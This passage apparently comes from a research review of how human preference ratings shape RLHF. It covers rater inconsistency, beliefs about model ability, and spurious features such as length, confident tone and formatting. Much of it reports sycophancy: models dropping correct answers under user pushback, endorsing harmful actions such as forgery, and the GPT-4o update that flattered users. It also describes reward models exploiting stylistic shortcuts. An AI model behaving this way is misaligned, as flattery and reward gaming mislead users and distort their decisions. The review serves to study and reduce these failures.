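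In 44 of the inconsistent PRISM cases, the prompt, the response and the model were identical. The team classified 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as errors such as careless reading, and one as a real but unsettled view. One rater scored the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored the same noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

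These are proportions of the inconsistent cases, not of all ratings. The researchers also relied on their own judgement of the content to classify the cases. They treated the greeting as a non-attitude because it contains so little to like or dislike, but the rater may have been comparing it with other responses on the screen.

The PluriHarms test used only seven pairs of prompts, and a single researcher decided how the prompts in each pair should compare. In three pairs, both prompts made the same request in different words. People's ratings of the two prompts differed by 15 points or less in 71% of these cases, and by more than 30 in 17%. One person gave the maximum harm rating to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and zero to a reworded version.

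In the best-known result, removing inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts. To measure inconsistency, PluriHarms grouped prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and compared how much each person's scores varied within a theme with how much they varied across random selections of that person's ratings. The more consistent half of raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the less consistent half.

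In a simulation in the paper's appendix, five randomly drawn raters judged each prompt, with a score of 50 separating harmless from harmful. Drawing only from the more consistent half of the raters changed 17 verdicts compared with drawing from everyone, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed 11. The appendix doesn't derive the 18.6% from these counts.

The less consistent raters may still have had real opinions. A theme can contain both mild and severe prompts, so a rater who distinguishes carefully between them will give varied scores, while one who rates everything near 100 will look consistent. This could explain some of the link between consistency and severity. If so, the filter may remove lenient or discerning raters along with unreliable ones. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

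They also concede that many ratings are probably sound. When one response is clearly better, raters are likely to understand the question the same way and have stable views. Comparing two concrete answers can also be easier than answering an abstract political question. Both datasets contain numerical scores, whereas developers mostly collect comparisons. A rater whose scores drift by 20 points between sessions might still rank two responses in the same order. The doubts are strongest for judgements about harm, politics or emotional support.

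Developers can check for some of these problems fairly cheaply. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items would add about $250 to a $5,000 rating job. They also recommend letting raters say they are unsure.

Asking raters for reasons is a less reliable check. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI responses and then explain their choice. Four times per person, the explanation page showed the response they had rejected as if they had chosen it. Raters missed 91% of the 200 swaps. One rater had chosen an answer that linked Lucifer's name to the planet Venus. When shown the other answer, which said Lucifer was itself a planet, the rater praised it as "specific and accurate".

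A convincing explanation is weak evidence that the rater had those reasons when choosing. But the original choices weren't necessarily arbitrary. Some of the explanations described the response the rater had really chosen, and ordinary training uses the first choice without any swap.

Wu also trained small reward models with some of the ratings deliberately reversed. The models learned almost nothing when the closest 30% of comparisons were reversed, but reversing the clearest 30% did much less damage. Unreliable ratings may therefore matter most in close cases, where raters are also most likely to make up their minds on the spot.

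### What raters believe about the model

Even a rater with firm views may be judging more than the response in front of her. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) describes a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver but could be fatal for a clumsy one. A rater who watches the car drive safely along the cliff may still prefer the inland road if she doubts the car could do it again.

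The team tested whether such beliefs affect ratings, using clips of a simulated self-driving car. One group first watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched neither. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, each with a faster, riskier drive and a slower, safer one. People who had seen the crash favoured the safer drives more than people who had seen good driving did (p = 0.015), but the effect was small. Neither group differed significantly from the group that had seen no introductory video.

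The team recruited 259 people but analysed only 46 in each group after attention checks and balancing. It also used only answers that people had given with extreme confidence. The study is therefore modest evidence that beliefs about ability can change ratings, and it did not involve a language model.

A separate simulation showed why this could matter for training. An agent had to reach a goal while avoiding cliffs, and simulated raters judged its routes according to how reliable they thought the agent was. When the agent made no random moves, it earned an average of 7.92 points after training on ratings that assumed this, but only 3.47 after training on ratings that assumed half its moves were random. Overconfidence also lowered scores. When half the agent's moves were random, it scored −8.45 with raters who assumed perfect control and −7.36 with raters who knew its limits. But accurate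 beliefs weren't always best, since at 10% random moves the agent scored higher with raters who assumed perfect control.

Something similar could happen with text. A rater who thinks a model is bad at arithmetic might prefer an answer that tells the user to find a calculator. If the model can do the sum, training on that choice would make it less useful. Dandekar and colleagues suggest telling raters about a system's known limitations, or showing them its latest behaviour during training.

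### Whether preferences are the right target

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that satisfying raters' preferences would be the wrong goal for a general-purpose assistant, even if those preferences were stable and well informed and all raters understood the question in the same way.

A preference ranks two options but doesn't include the reason for the ranking. Someone may want blunt comments on a report because she values honesty about her work. From that preference alone, an assistant can learn little about how to speak to her after a bereavement. It would need to understand the values behind her choice to work out what she would want then.

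People's values also don't always produce a ranking. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone who must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither option without considering them equally good. If they were equally good, adding $100 to one should make her prefer it, but it probably wouldn't. A reward model can't represent this difference because it gives each option a single score, and when two scores are equal, even a small improvement to one option makes it the better one.

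It is also unclear which preferences should count. Most users might say they would enjoy a model that could generate copyrighted short stories, but the same people might answer differently if asked what such a model should be allowed to do, given the law and the interests of writers. Preferences also change over time, sometimes because of addiction or because people have adapted to oppression. A system that tries to satisfy someone's current preferences may end up manipulating them.

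Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore propose that AI systems should meet standards suited to their roles, such as those of a good assistant, and that everyone with a stake in a system should help negotiate them. Ratings would serve as data about those standards. In their view, RLHF already works much like this, although it is usually described in terms of preferences. A rater can judge how well a response follows instructions without saying whether she would enjoy it. Researchers often blur this distinction. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a 2026 review of 94 papers, found that most did not define values and relied heavily on preferences as a stand-in.

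The best reply is that developers should aim for the preferences people would have if they knew more and had thought harder. For example, users who understood how the copyrighted stories would affect writers might no longer want the model to produce them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this as a partial solution. They also accept that a single score can work well for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or solving maths homework, where people readily trade one consideration against another. But they still object that some changes in values don't come from learning more. Someone who adopts a new way of life may come to want different things, and neither the old preferences nor the new ones need be better informed.

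Standards have some of the same problems, though. People disagree about what a good assistant should do, and developers can learn their views only by asking. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that people readily endorse abstract principles they have never seriously considered. Developers who replace preferences with standards therefore still have to ask careful questions, but they gain a reason to reject a popular response that falls short of the standard.

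Ratings could also teach an assistant to respect choices that belong to the user. If someone is deciding whether to emigrate, for example, raters could reward the assistant for explaining what she stands to gain and lose and leaving the decision to her. This would work only if raters preferred that response even when they were sure which country they would choose themselves.

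## Why raters reward agreement, and how training amplifies it

Sycophancy means endorsing a user's stated or implied view, or flattering the user, at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. For example, if the user who is deciding whether to emigrate mentions that she won't need a visa when she will, an assistant that goes along with this is being sycophantic.

The usual explanation is that raters favour responses that agree with the user, the reward model learns to score agreement highly, and training a model to score well makes it agree more often. There is evidence for each step, but raters' preference for agreement is fairly weak, and on many prompts optimizing for the scores makes a model less sycophantic.

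### What counts as sycophancy

An assistant can be polite and still correct people, for example by gently telling a user that they need a visa. Deferring to someone's taste isn't sycophancy either, since a preference for Lisbon over Porto doesn't need correcting. An assistant that would have told anyone that no visa was necessary has made a mistake, but it isn't being sycophantic.

Researchers tell sycophancy from ignorance by asking the same question with and without the user's opinion. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) did this with five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. These models are now out of date, but the tests are still in use. When the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%. When the user responded to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly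 admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. The assistants could identify who wrote 15 famous poems, but often repeated a user's mistake about who wrote them. In one case, an assistant that could correctly attribute "Song" to John Donne credited it to Sylvia Plath after the user did.

A user's doubt is some evidence of an error, so an assistant should sometimes reconsider. It fails when it gives up a well-supported answer even though the user has offered no new reason.

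Advice about conduct can't be checked against a known correct answer. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) use the term social sycophancy for excessive affirmation of users' actions, perspectives or self-image. If a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the assistant replies "You did what's right for you", the reply flatters the user even though it contradicts what they said. The team compared models' verdicts with other people's, which is a weaker standard than a checkable fact because a community can be wrong.

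### How strongly raters favour agreement

To find out what raters reward, Sharma and colleagues sampled 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness data of Anthropic's 2022 project. They used GPT-4 to describe how the two responses in each pair differed on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's beliefs. They then fitted a statistical model to predict the rater's choice from these differences. It correctly predicted 71.3% of choices in new comparisons, making it about as accurate as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

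Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the features most predictive of raters' preferences, though not always the top one. Raters also rewarded truthfulness. No single feature changed a response's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points, so a response that agreed with the user would win at most about 56% of comparisons with otherwise equal responses. Training can enlarge this small edge. Under the exponential formula, a response with a 56% win rate that starts at 50% of the model's output would reach 72% at β = 4.

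A larger study from Meta suggests that the preference is even weaker. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophantic. They had a language model judge whether each user's claim was valid and how strongly each response supported or challenged it. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which raters chose the more agreeable response, minus the percentage in which they chose the less agreeable one.

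| Collection | Raters | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid claims about morals or relationships |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | Crowdworkers in the role of users | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public website | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | People in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In all three collections, the most common result was a tie. Much of the remaining preference was for agreeing with people who were right. Chatbot Arena is the clear exception, because its voters strongly favoured responses that validated mistaken moral and interpersonal claims. Their preference for agreement also grew from 7.8 points when the stakes were low to 16.3 when they were high, while in HH-RLHF the same preference fell from 12.5 to 2.9. The instructions and examples differed across the collections, so there may be no single human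 preference for agreement to measure.

A reward model could still learn to favor agreement from unbiased ratings, because if most users in the dataset are right, responses that agree with them are usually also accurate. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raised this possibility but did not train a model on the ratings to test it. They also relied on an automated grader, although it matched the majority of human labels on 92% of 299 test items.

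Raters approve of some sycophantic answers because they are fooled. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user stated one and asked for comment. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored a persuasive answer endorsing the misconception higher than a correction 95% of the time. That comparison was lopsided, because the agreeable answer was the best of 4,096 attempts and the correction gave no details. A correction that explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the agreeable answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored lower 45% of the time.

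Crowdworkers also usually preferred the explained correction, but less reliably on harder misconceptions. Because they had not written the prompts and couldn't look anything up, their mistakes suggest that they had trouble recognizing the truth, not that they wanted to please the user.

### What the reward model learns

A preference for agreement turns into scores through what Shapira and colleagues call mixed pairs, in which one response agrees with the user's false belief and the other corrects it. Comparing two agreeing responses doesn't show whether agreement scores higher than correction.

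For each mixed pair, let P be the probability that raters choose the agreeing response. The mixed-pair bias statistic is the average log-odds of that choice, weighted by how often the base model would produce each response:

B = average of ln(P / (1 − P))

If the Bradley–Terry formula fits the raters, the log-odds that they prefer one response to another equal the difference between the two responses' scores. B then equals the average score of agreeing responses minus the average score of corrections, so when B is positive, the reward model scores agreeing responses higher on average.

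It may seem that B must be positive if raters usually prefer agreement, but that isn't so. Suppose a user believes that antibiotics cure colds. Nine in ten of the agreeing answers are mild, and each beats a correction 60% of the time. The tenth tells the user to double the dose, and it wins only 1% of the time. Agreement then wins 54% of all mixed comparisons, yet

B = 0.9 · ln(0.60/0.40) + 0.1 · ln(0.01/0.99) ≈ 0.365 − 0.460 ≈ −0.09

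The average score therefore favours correction. One lopsided loss outweighs nine narrow wins, because log-odds fall without limit as a probability approaches zero. If the reckless answer had won 3% of its comparisons instead of 1%, B would have been slightly positive. Shapira and colleagues prove that agreement can win any share of comparisons short of 100% and still have the lower average score.

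This protection disappears quickly as optimization pressure (β) increases, because the average score determines the direction of change only when pressure is weak. If every correction scores zero, mild agreement scores about 0.41 and the reckless answer about −4.6. For a model that starts by agreeing half the time, training slightly favours correction when β is below about 0.1. The agreement rate rises to 57% at β = 1 and 82% at β = 4. By then training has almost eliminated the reckless answer, leaving the mild agreement that most raters prefer. High pressure can also favour correction, even when agreement has the better average, if a few corrections have extremely high scores.

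If raters' choices don't fit the Bradley–Terry formula, B guarantees a higher average score for agreement only when it exceeds a margin of error. For example, suppose all the actual and predicted win rates lie between 10% and 90%, and the predictions are off by two percentage points on average. The margin is then 0.02 / (0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 0.22, which corresponds to agreement winning about 56% of comparisons. That is about the largest effect found for any single feature in the Anthropic data, so a bias of that size might not reliably raise agreement's average score.

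Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggested an answer or challenged the model's previous one. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 responses when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate and correct mistakes. Public reward models trained on human comparisons then scored all 128. The responses written to support the user had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts.

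Responses that corrected the user had the higher average score on most prompts, but a developer would still be rewarding errors on a large minority. The exact share is uncertain. The instructions may have made the agreeing responses more upbeat or confident, and the team didn't control for length or sentiment. One of the prompts asked "What is your favorite color?" and suggested blue, so there was no error to correct. The largest of the three reward models had about 7 billion parameters, far fewer than many commercial ones, although the share was similar across the sizes tested.

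### What optimization adds

The next step is from scores to behaviour. Let A equal 1 when a response agrees with the user's false belief and 0 when it doesn't. From the closed-form solution for the trained model, Shapira and colleagues derive the exact change in how often the model agrees:

agreement rate after training − agreement rate before = Cov(A, exp(β · r)) / Z

Here r is a response's score, and Z is the average of exp(β · r) over the base model's responses. Cov is the covariance between A and exp(β · r), which is positive when agreeing responses have a higher average exp(β · r) than the others. Under the closed-form solution, the trained model's agreement rate is the base model's average of A · exp(β · r), divided by Z. Subtracting the base model's agreement rate gives Cov / Z.

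Since Z is always positive, the covariance alone determines whether agreement rises or falls. The theorem applies to any behaviour that can be measured in a response, such as telling jokes or using bullet points.

For a behaviour that is either present or absent, the change can also be written as

p · (1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀) / Z

where p is the original agreement rate, and m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(β · r) among agreeing and non-agreeing responses. The factor p · (1 − p) is largest when the base model is undecided. Suppose every agreeing answer beats every correction 60% of the time. At β = 4, training raises an agreement rate of 50% to 84%, but a rate of 1% only to about 5%. A model that already corrects a misconception almost every time gives the reward model little agreement to select.

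The team used best-of-N selection on a version of Llama 3 to test whether sycophancy changed in the predicted direction. Selecting from more responses made the winning answer more sycophantic on prompts where the reward model had favoured agreement, and less sycophantic on the others. The result is more convincing because the earlier scores came from a different model's responses. A version of Llama 3 trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic overall than the version it started from.

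Anthropic's results with Claude 2 were also mixed. When Sharma and colleagues used its reward model to pick the best of up to 32 responses, the chosen responses were less likely to repeat users' wrong answers or misattributions of poems. During reinforcement learning, however, the model became more likely to repeat the misattributions and to praise arguments the user liked. It was already somewhat sycophantic before this stage, so pre-training or supervised fine-tuning must have contributed.

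In a harder test, the team told a model to be sycophantic, drew 4,096 responses to each misconception, and selected the one the reward model scored highest. On the hardest misconceptions, the selected response was sycophantic about 75% of the time. A scorer that always preferred the truth would have reduced this to 25%, so for about half of these misconceptions, a truthful answer was available but the reward model scored a sycophantic one higher.

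Bhattacharjee and colleagues isolated the effect of the scorer by training the same model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, many times under different grading instructions. An AI judge gave the scores, so the experiment concerns amplification, not human raters. They chose 20 values, including empathy, supportiveness and courtesy, that sounded harmless but that screening suggested were likely to make a judge favour sycophancy. For each value, one set of instructions emphasized it and another emphasized its opposite.

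After 1,000 training steps, the models trained on the values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposites and 37.9% for a model trained with neutral instructions. The gap between values and opposites grew throughout training, from about a third of a percentage point after ten steps to 2.95 points. It went in the same direction for all 20 values and was largest for supportiveness, at almost six points.

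Some of the grading instructions encouraged sycophancy in ways that the names of the values didn't suggest. Those for social harmony favoured answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". When the team repeated the experiment with 20 values drawn at random, emphasizing self-expression made the model more sycophantic, while emphasizing realistic expectations or intellectual objectivity made it less so. Whether training on values produces flattery therefore depends on whether the grading instructions treat disagreement as a fault.

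### When users rate their own conversations

A rater may favour agreement because she finds a supportive reply kinder, even if she thinks the user is wrong, or because she shares the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the second reason matters more when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the responses, as when a chatbot's users press a thumbs-up button, because a separate rater would sometimes hold a different view. If they are right, feedback from users should produce more sycophantic models than feedback from independent raters, but they have not tested this.

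Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States to study how people react when an assistant takes their side. In two of them, participants imagined a conflict in which online commenters had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their behaviour. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives in an eight-turn chat with a sycophantic or a critical model.

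Participants rated the sycophantic replies about 9–15% higher in quality, trusted the sycophantic model more, and were 13% more willing to return to it. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes another experiment in which people also trusted sycophantic models more and thought them less biased.

The same replies changed how people saw their conflicts. After the live chat, people who had used the sycophantic model rated themselves 25% more in the right than those who had used the critical one, and were 10% less willing to make amends. The effects were larger in the imagined conflicts. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had read criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read endorsement. Making the reply warmer or more machine-like didn't significantly change these effects.

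The experiments had no neutral condition, because the researchers found that people often took neutral replies as approval. The higher ratings may therefore reflect dislike of criticism as much as enjoyment of praise. Either reaction puts correction at a disadvantage in training. Developers also cannot count on users to notice the problem, because participants often described the sycophantic models as "objective" or "fair".

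On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. On 27 April the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On 28 April it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

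The GPT‑4o update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It noted that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable responses, and that the model's memory of earlier conversations could make sycophancy worse in some cases. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

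This is the best-known example of ratings making a deployed model more sycophantic, but it is not a clean experiment because the company changed several things at once and published no measurements that separate their effects. The company also described its explanation as an early assessment. The thumbs-up data may have caused most of the increase in sycophancy, or it may have added only a little to the effects of the other changes.

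The failure of the pre-launch checks is easier to explain. A small group of users tried the new model and liked it. But these trials relied partly on thumbs-up ratings and side-by-side preferences, so they were likely to share the bias of the new reward signal. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's launch process had no evaluation for sycophancy. The company trusted the users' ratings over the testers' doubts, which it later called the wrong decision. It promised to add sycophancy tests and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the trial results look good.

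### Penalizing agreement

If a reward model gives agreement too high a score, a developer can subtract points for it:

corrected score = r − λ · A

The penalty applies only when the user's view is false, and λ sets its size. Shapira and colleagues work out the smallest λ that stops training from increasing agreement:

λ = (1/β) · ln(m₁/m₀)

If this value is negative, the reward model already favours correction and no penalty is needed. When every agreeing answer beats every correction 60% of the time, λ is ln 1.5, or about 0.41, which exactly cancels the advantage. The penalty is the same for all agreeing responses, so it preserves the reward model's ranking among agreeing responses and among corrections. The penalty produces the model closest to what ordinary RLHF would have produced, among those that agree no more often than the starting model.

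The guarantee is only that training can't make sycophancy worse, so a base model that already agrees with a misconception half the time may continue to do so. Calculating a separate λ for each prompt would also take too much computation. In practice, a developer would use one penalty for all prompts, which stops agreement from rising on average, though it may still rise on some prompts.

Papadatos and Freedman (2024) tested a penalty of this kind in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*. They trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to detect signs of sycophancy in the reward model's internal activity. Subtracting points when the probe found them made several open-source language models less sycophantic. Shapira and colleagues have not tested whether their minimal penalty preserves more of the benefits of training than a cruder one.

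A penalty on agreement is only as good as the detector behind it. The detector has to identify the user's view even when she only implies it, for example by asking why so-called experts lie about climate change. It also has to distinguish a neutral response from an implicit endorsement, such as one that accepts her framing and omits the evidence against it. Because training favors high-scoring responses, the model will tend to learn whatever kinds of agreement the detector misses. The developer also needs to know which views are false, because a penalty on all agreement would teach the model to contradict people who are right.

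Sharma and colleagues tried a simpler fix that needs no detector. They showed the reward model an exchange before each conversation, in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant promised to give them. The reward model then consistently selected less sycophantic responses, but it still fell well short of an ideal scorer on the misconceptions.

Developers could also change the preference data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest checking it for claims that need correction and rebalancing it where raters rewarded agreement with those claims. This addresses the problem earlier, but someone still has to judge which claims are wrong.

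### How sycophantic models were in 2026

There appear to be no comparable public figures for models released in late 2026. The most recent comparison, by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, covers 14 models, up to GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its prompts were designed to elicit inappropriate agreement, which the models gave at rates from 0.18% to 47.88%. This suggests that developers can make sycophancy rare, at least on tests of this kind. The Associated Press (2026) reported that in December 2025 Anthropic described its work to make its newest models "the least sycophantic of any to date".

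Older models did much worse when people asked for personal advice. Cheng and colleagues tested 11, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini, Llama and DeepSeek. On general advice questions, human responses endorsed the user's actions 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48% higher, apparently in percentage points. The models also sided with the poster in 51% of 2,000 Reddit disputes where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They endorsed harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature, 47% of the time. These figures count only responses that clearly approved or disapproved, and they come from different tests, so they don't measure how much models have improved since.

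Conditions in a real product can also raise the rate. In the 14-model comparison, inappropriate agreement averaged 34% when users seemed unwilling to hear disagreement and 14% when they seemed open to it. Many assistants now store information about their users, and placing a short description of the user directly before the question raised the average rate by seven points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A description of somebody else made little difference. The users and descriptions were artificial, so rates in everyday use could be quite different.

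## Length, confidence and style mistaken for quality

Length, a confident tone, tidy formatting and certain words can help a response win a comparison without making it better, just as agreeing with the user can. Each of these can be a spurious feature, which predicts ratings without itself improving the response.

### When length is a merit

A roast chicken recipe that includes the oven temperature is longer and better than one that omits it, so a rater who picks the longer recipe has chosen well. A third recipe that adds only a paragraph about the joys of home cooking is padded, though some raters may still prefer it.

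*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) defines a spurious feature relative to a list of features, which might include length, completeness and tone. A feature on the list is spurious if expected quality doesn't depend on it among responses to the same prompt that match on all the other listed features.

By this definition, length is spurious in the recipes if completeness is on the list. If it isn't, length stands in for completeness, and longer recipes are better on average. Whether length is spurious also depends on the collection of responses, because the extra text in longer responses may be mostly padding in one collection and mostly steps that shorter responses omit in another. Ratings alone can't settle the question, because they don't record the rater's reasons.

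### Three sources of a spurious preference

Some spurious features reflect raters' taste. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) found that responses written in paragraphs instead of bullet points had a 48-point lower chance of winning in the Community Alignment ratings. They estimate that 18% of the raters preferred paragraphs.

Other features predict ratings by coincidence. In the same collection, responses that emphasized sustainability were 34 points less likely to win. Three quarters of the raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left, so hostility to environmentalism probably isn't the main reason. The examples suggest that sustainability was irrelevant to those prompts. A reward model trained on the ratings could still learn to give lower scores to environmental advice even when a user wants it.

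The reward model can also add a bias of its own by relying on features that are easy to detect. In open preference datasets, raters chose the longer response in 56–63% of comparisons. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) note in *Patterning in Practice* that reward models trained on such data turn this mild imbalance into a strong link between length and score.

To find out why a reward model favors a feature such as length or confidence, researchers can write two versions of a response that differ only in that feature. If people also prefer the version the model favors, the bias reflects their taste. If people have no preference but the model scores one version higher, it has learned a coincidental pattern or a shortcut.

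### Confident wording and missed errors

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether a confident tone makes people miss factual errors. Its models are obsolete, but the main result is about people. The models wrote news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides under hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or cautious. One group of crowdworkers scored overall quality, another marked errors, and a third rated how assertive each response was. Because the instructions could also change how many errors the models actually made, the researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

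The crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers, and they missed more in assertive responses. They thought the cautious responses contained more factual errors than responses written without instructions about tone, whereas the researchers found fewer. The cautious responses tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong.

The comparison only roughly isolates tone. The instruction to be cautious raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%. The team excluded refusals from the main results, but the remaining responses still differed in length. The researchers also acknowledge that their own labels were not strictly unbiased.

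Overall scores reflected factual errors only weakly. In a separate test on 900 responses, refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, while getting facts wrong or misrepresenting the supplied text lowered it much less. Crowdworkers also had trouble judging accuracy separately from other qualities. They marked a response as less factual when it belonged to a different prompt, even though their instructions told them to ignore the prompt when judging facts.

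More assertive responses got higher quality scores (a correlation of 0.68), but this doesn't show which caused which. Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF on a lot of preference data, gave responses that sounded more assertive than the other models' responses of the same quality. Hosking and colleagues call this preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness, but it is weak because Llama 2 differed from the other models in many ways besides its use of ratings.

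### Length, layout and favourite words

The RM-Bench test measures how much style affects a reward model's scores. A language model rewrites correct and incorrect answers in plainer styles, so that each answer has a short version, a detailed version in plain text, and a detailed version with headings and lists. The reward model must score the correct answer higher, whichever style each answer is in. Wang and colleagues ran the test on a reward model with 9 billion parameters, before and after a correction.

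| Reward model | Correct answer has the richer style | Same style | Wrong answer has the richer style | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% |
| After reweighting the training data | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% |

When the wrong answer had the richer style, the ordinary reward model did worse than chance. Because the same answers appear in every style, the test isolates the effect of style on the reward model, but it doesn't show how much of that effect came from human raters' taste.

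Wang and colleagues estimated how each training pair affected the model's performance on the different parts of the test. To correct the model, they gave more weight to pairs that reduced its reliance on style and retrained it. Its accuracy rose 14 points where relying on style had caused errors and fell 14 points where relying on style had helped. Accuracy also fell 1.4 points on a separate benchmark and collapsed on safety prompts that a model should answer. The team traced most of that collapse to a small class of training pairs.

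Readers noticed early on that chatbots overused words such as "delve" and "intricate". In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) had two versions of Llama 3.2 continue about 10,000 medical abstracts from 2020. One was the base model, and the other had also been through instruction tuning and preference training. The verb "underscore" appeared 4 times per million words in the base model's text and 125 times in the other's. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51 per million, although the lower figure represents only one or two occurrences. This comparison can't separate the effect of ratings from the other differences between the two versions.

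The experiment better isolates the raters' influence. Juzek and Ward generated hundreds of versions of each of 50 abstracts and chose 30 pairs. The two versions in a pair had similar content and length, but one contained many more of the words that the trained Llama favoured. The 400 participants came from countries such as Kenya, Nigeria and the Philippines, because AI companies often recruit raters in the Global South. In the ratings that remained after almost half were excluded, participants chose the version with more of these words 52.4% of the time.

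That preference is real but tiny. Under the exponential formula, a response with a 52.4% win rate that starts at half of the model's output would reach only about 60% at β = 4. Ratings alone therefore seem unlikely to explain a thirtyfold increase in a word's use, unless optimization pressure was very high. The word with the largest increase, "nuanced", doesn't fit the explanation either, because participants chose the wordier version only 46.6% of the time when it contained that word. Juzek and Ward suggest that people may have started to notice the word and dislike it. They had removed texts containing "delve" and other notorious words for a similar reason, so the experiment doesn't show whether raters like "delve".

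### Finding preferences nobody thought to test

All of these studies began with a feature that somebody already suspected. Movva and colleagues developed a method that finds features in the preference data itself, and applied it to seven collections. They left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths problems, so that correctness wouldn't dominate the results. The method has three steps:

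1. **Find how the responses differ.** A program turns each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one response's embedding from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then learns to reconstruct each difference from a few of 32 features, using about four per pair.
2. **Describe each feature in words.** A language model reads five pairs in which the feature is strong and writes a description, such as "uses emojis". Another model applies the description to 300 further pairs, and the team keeps it only if the results match the feature's values.
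3. **Estimate which features predict the raters' choices.** A logistic regression, the same kind of formula as Bradley–Terry, predicts each choice from a feature and the difference in length. This gives the change in a response's chance of winning when the feature is present and length is held constant.

The first two steps don't use the ratings, so they show what a collection could reveal before anyone pays for ratings. Raters can express a preference only about qualities that vary between responses, and those depend on how the responses were obtained. PRISM and Community Alignment gave people the same instructions, but PRISM sampled from 21 models, whose responses differed in tone and in whether they engaged with the question. Community Alignment asked a single model for answers with diverse values, and those differed more in content.

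The features accounted for about two thirds of a reward model's improvement over guessing. In Community Alignment, some raters explained their choices, and 60% of these explanations matched at least one feature active in the pair being rated, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features. These results are correlations, so a feature may predict choices because of something else that accompanies it.

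| Collection | Raised the chance of winning | Lowered the chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Direct advice instead of a clarifying question (+7 points) | Uncertainty or deflection (−14); helping with violent or illegal requests (−14) |
| PRISM | Neutral, formal tone (+9) | Declining to give an opinion on a controversial topic (−14) |
| Community Alignment | Practical steps instead of advice about mindset (+17) | Emphasis on sustainability (−34) |
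| Chatbot Arena | Headings, lists and bold text (+19) | Refusing the request (−31) |

Raters across the preference datasets tended to favour direct, relevant answers and structured formatting, but most other preferences appeared in only one or a few datasets. Reddit users, who voted on comments written by other people, favoured slang and personal anecdotes. Jokes made a response more likely to win on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but less likely to win among HH-RLHF's crowdworkers. Reddit users also liked critical answers that stressed harms, while the people recruited for Community Alignment disliked such answers. Hired raters may be more serious because they are doing a job, but the prompts and responses also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of being paid. Developers often mix such datasets, which can give a model contradictory training.

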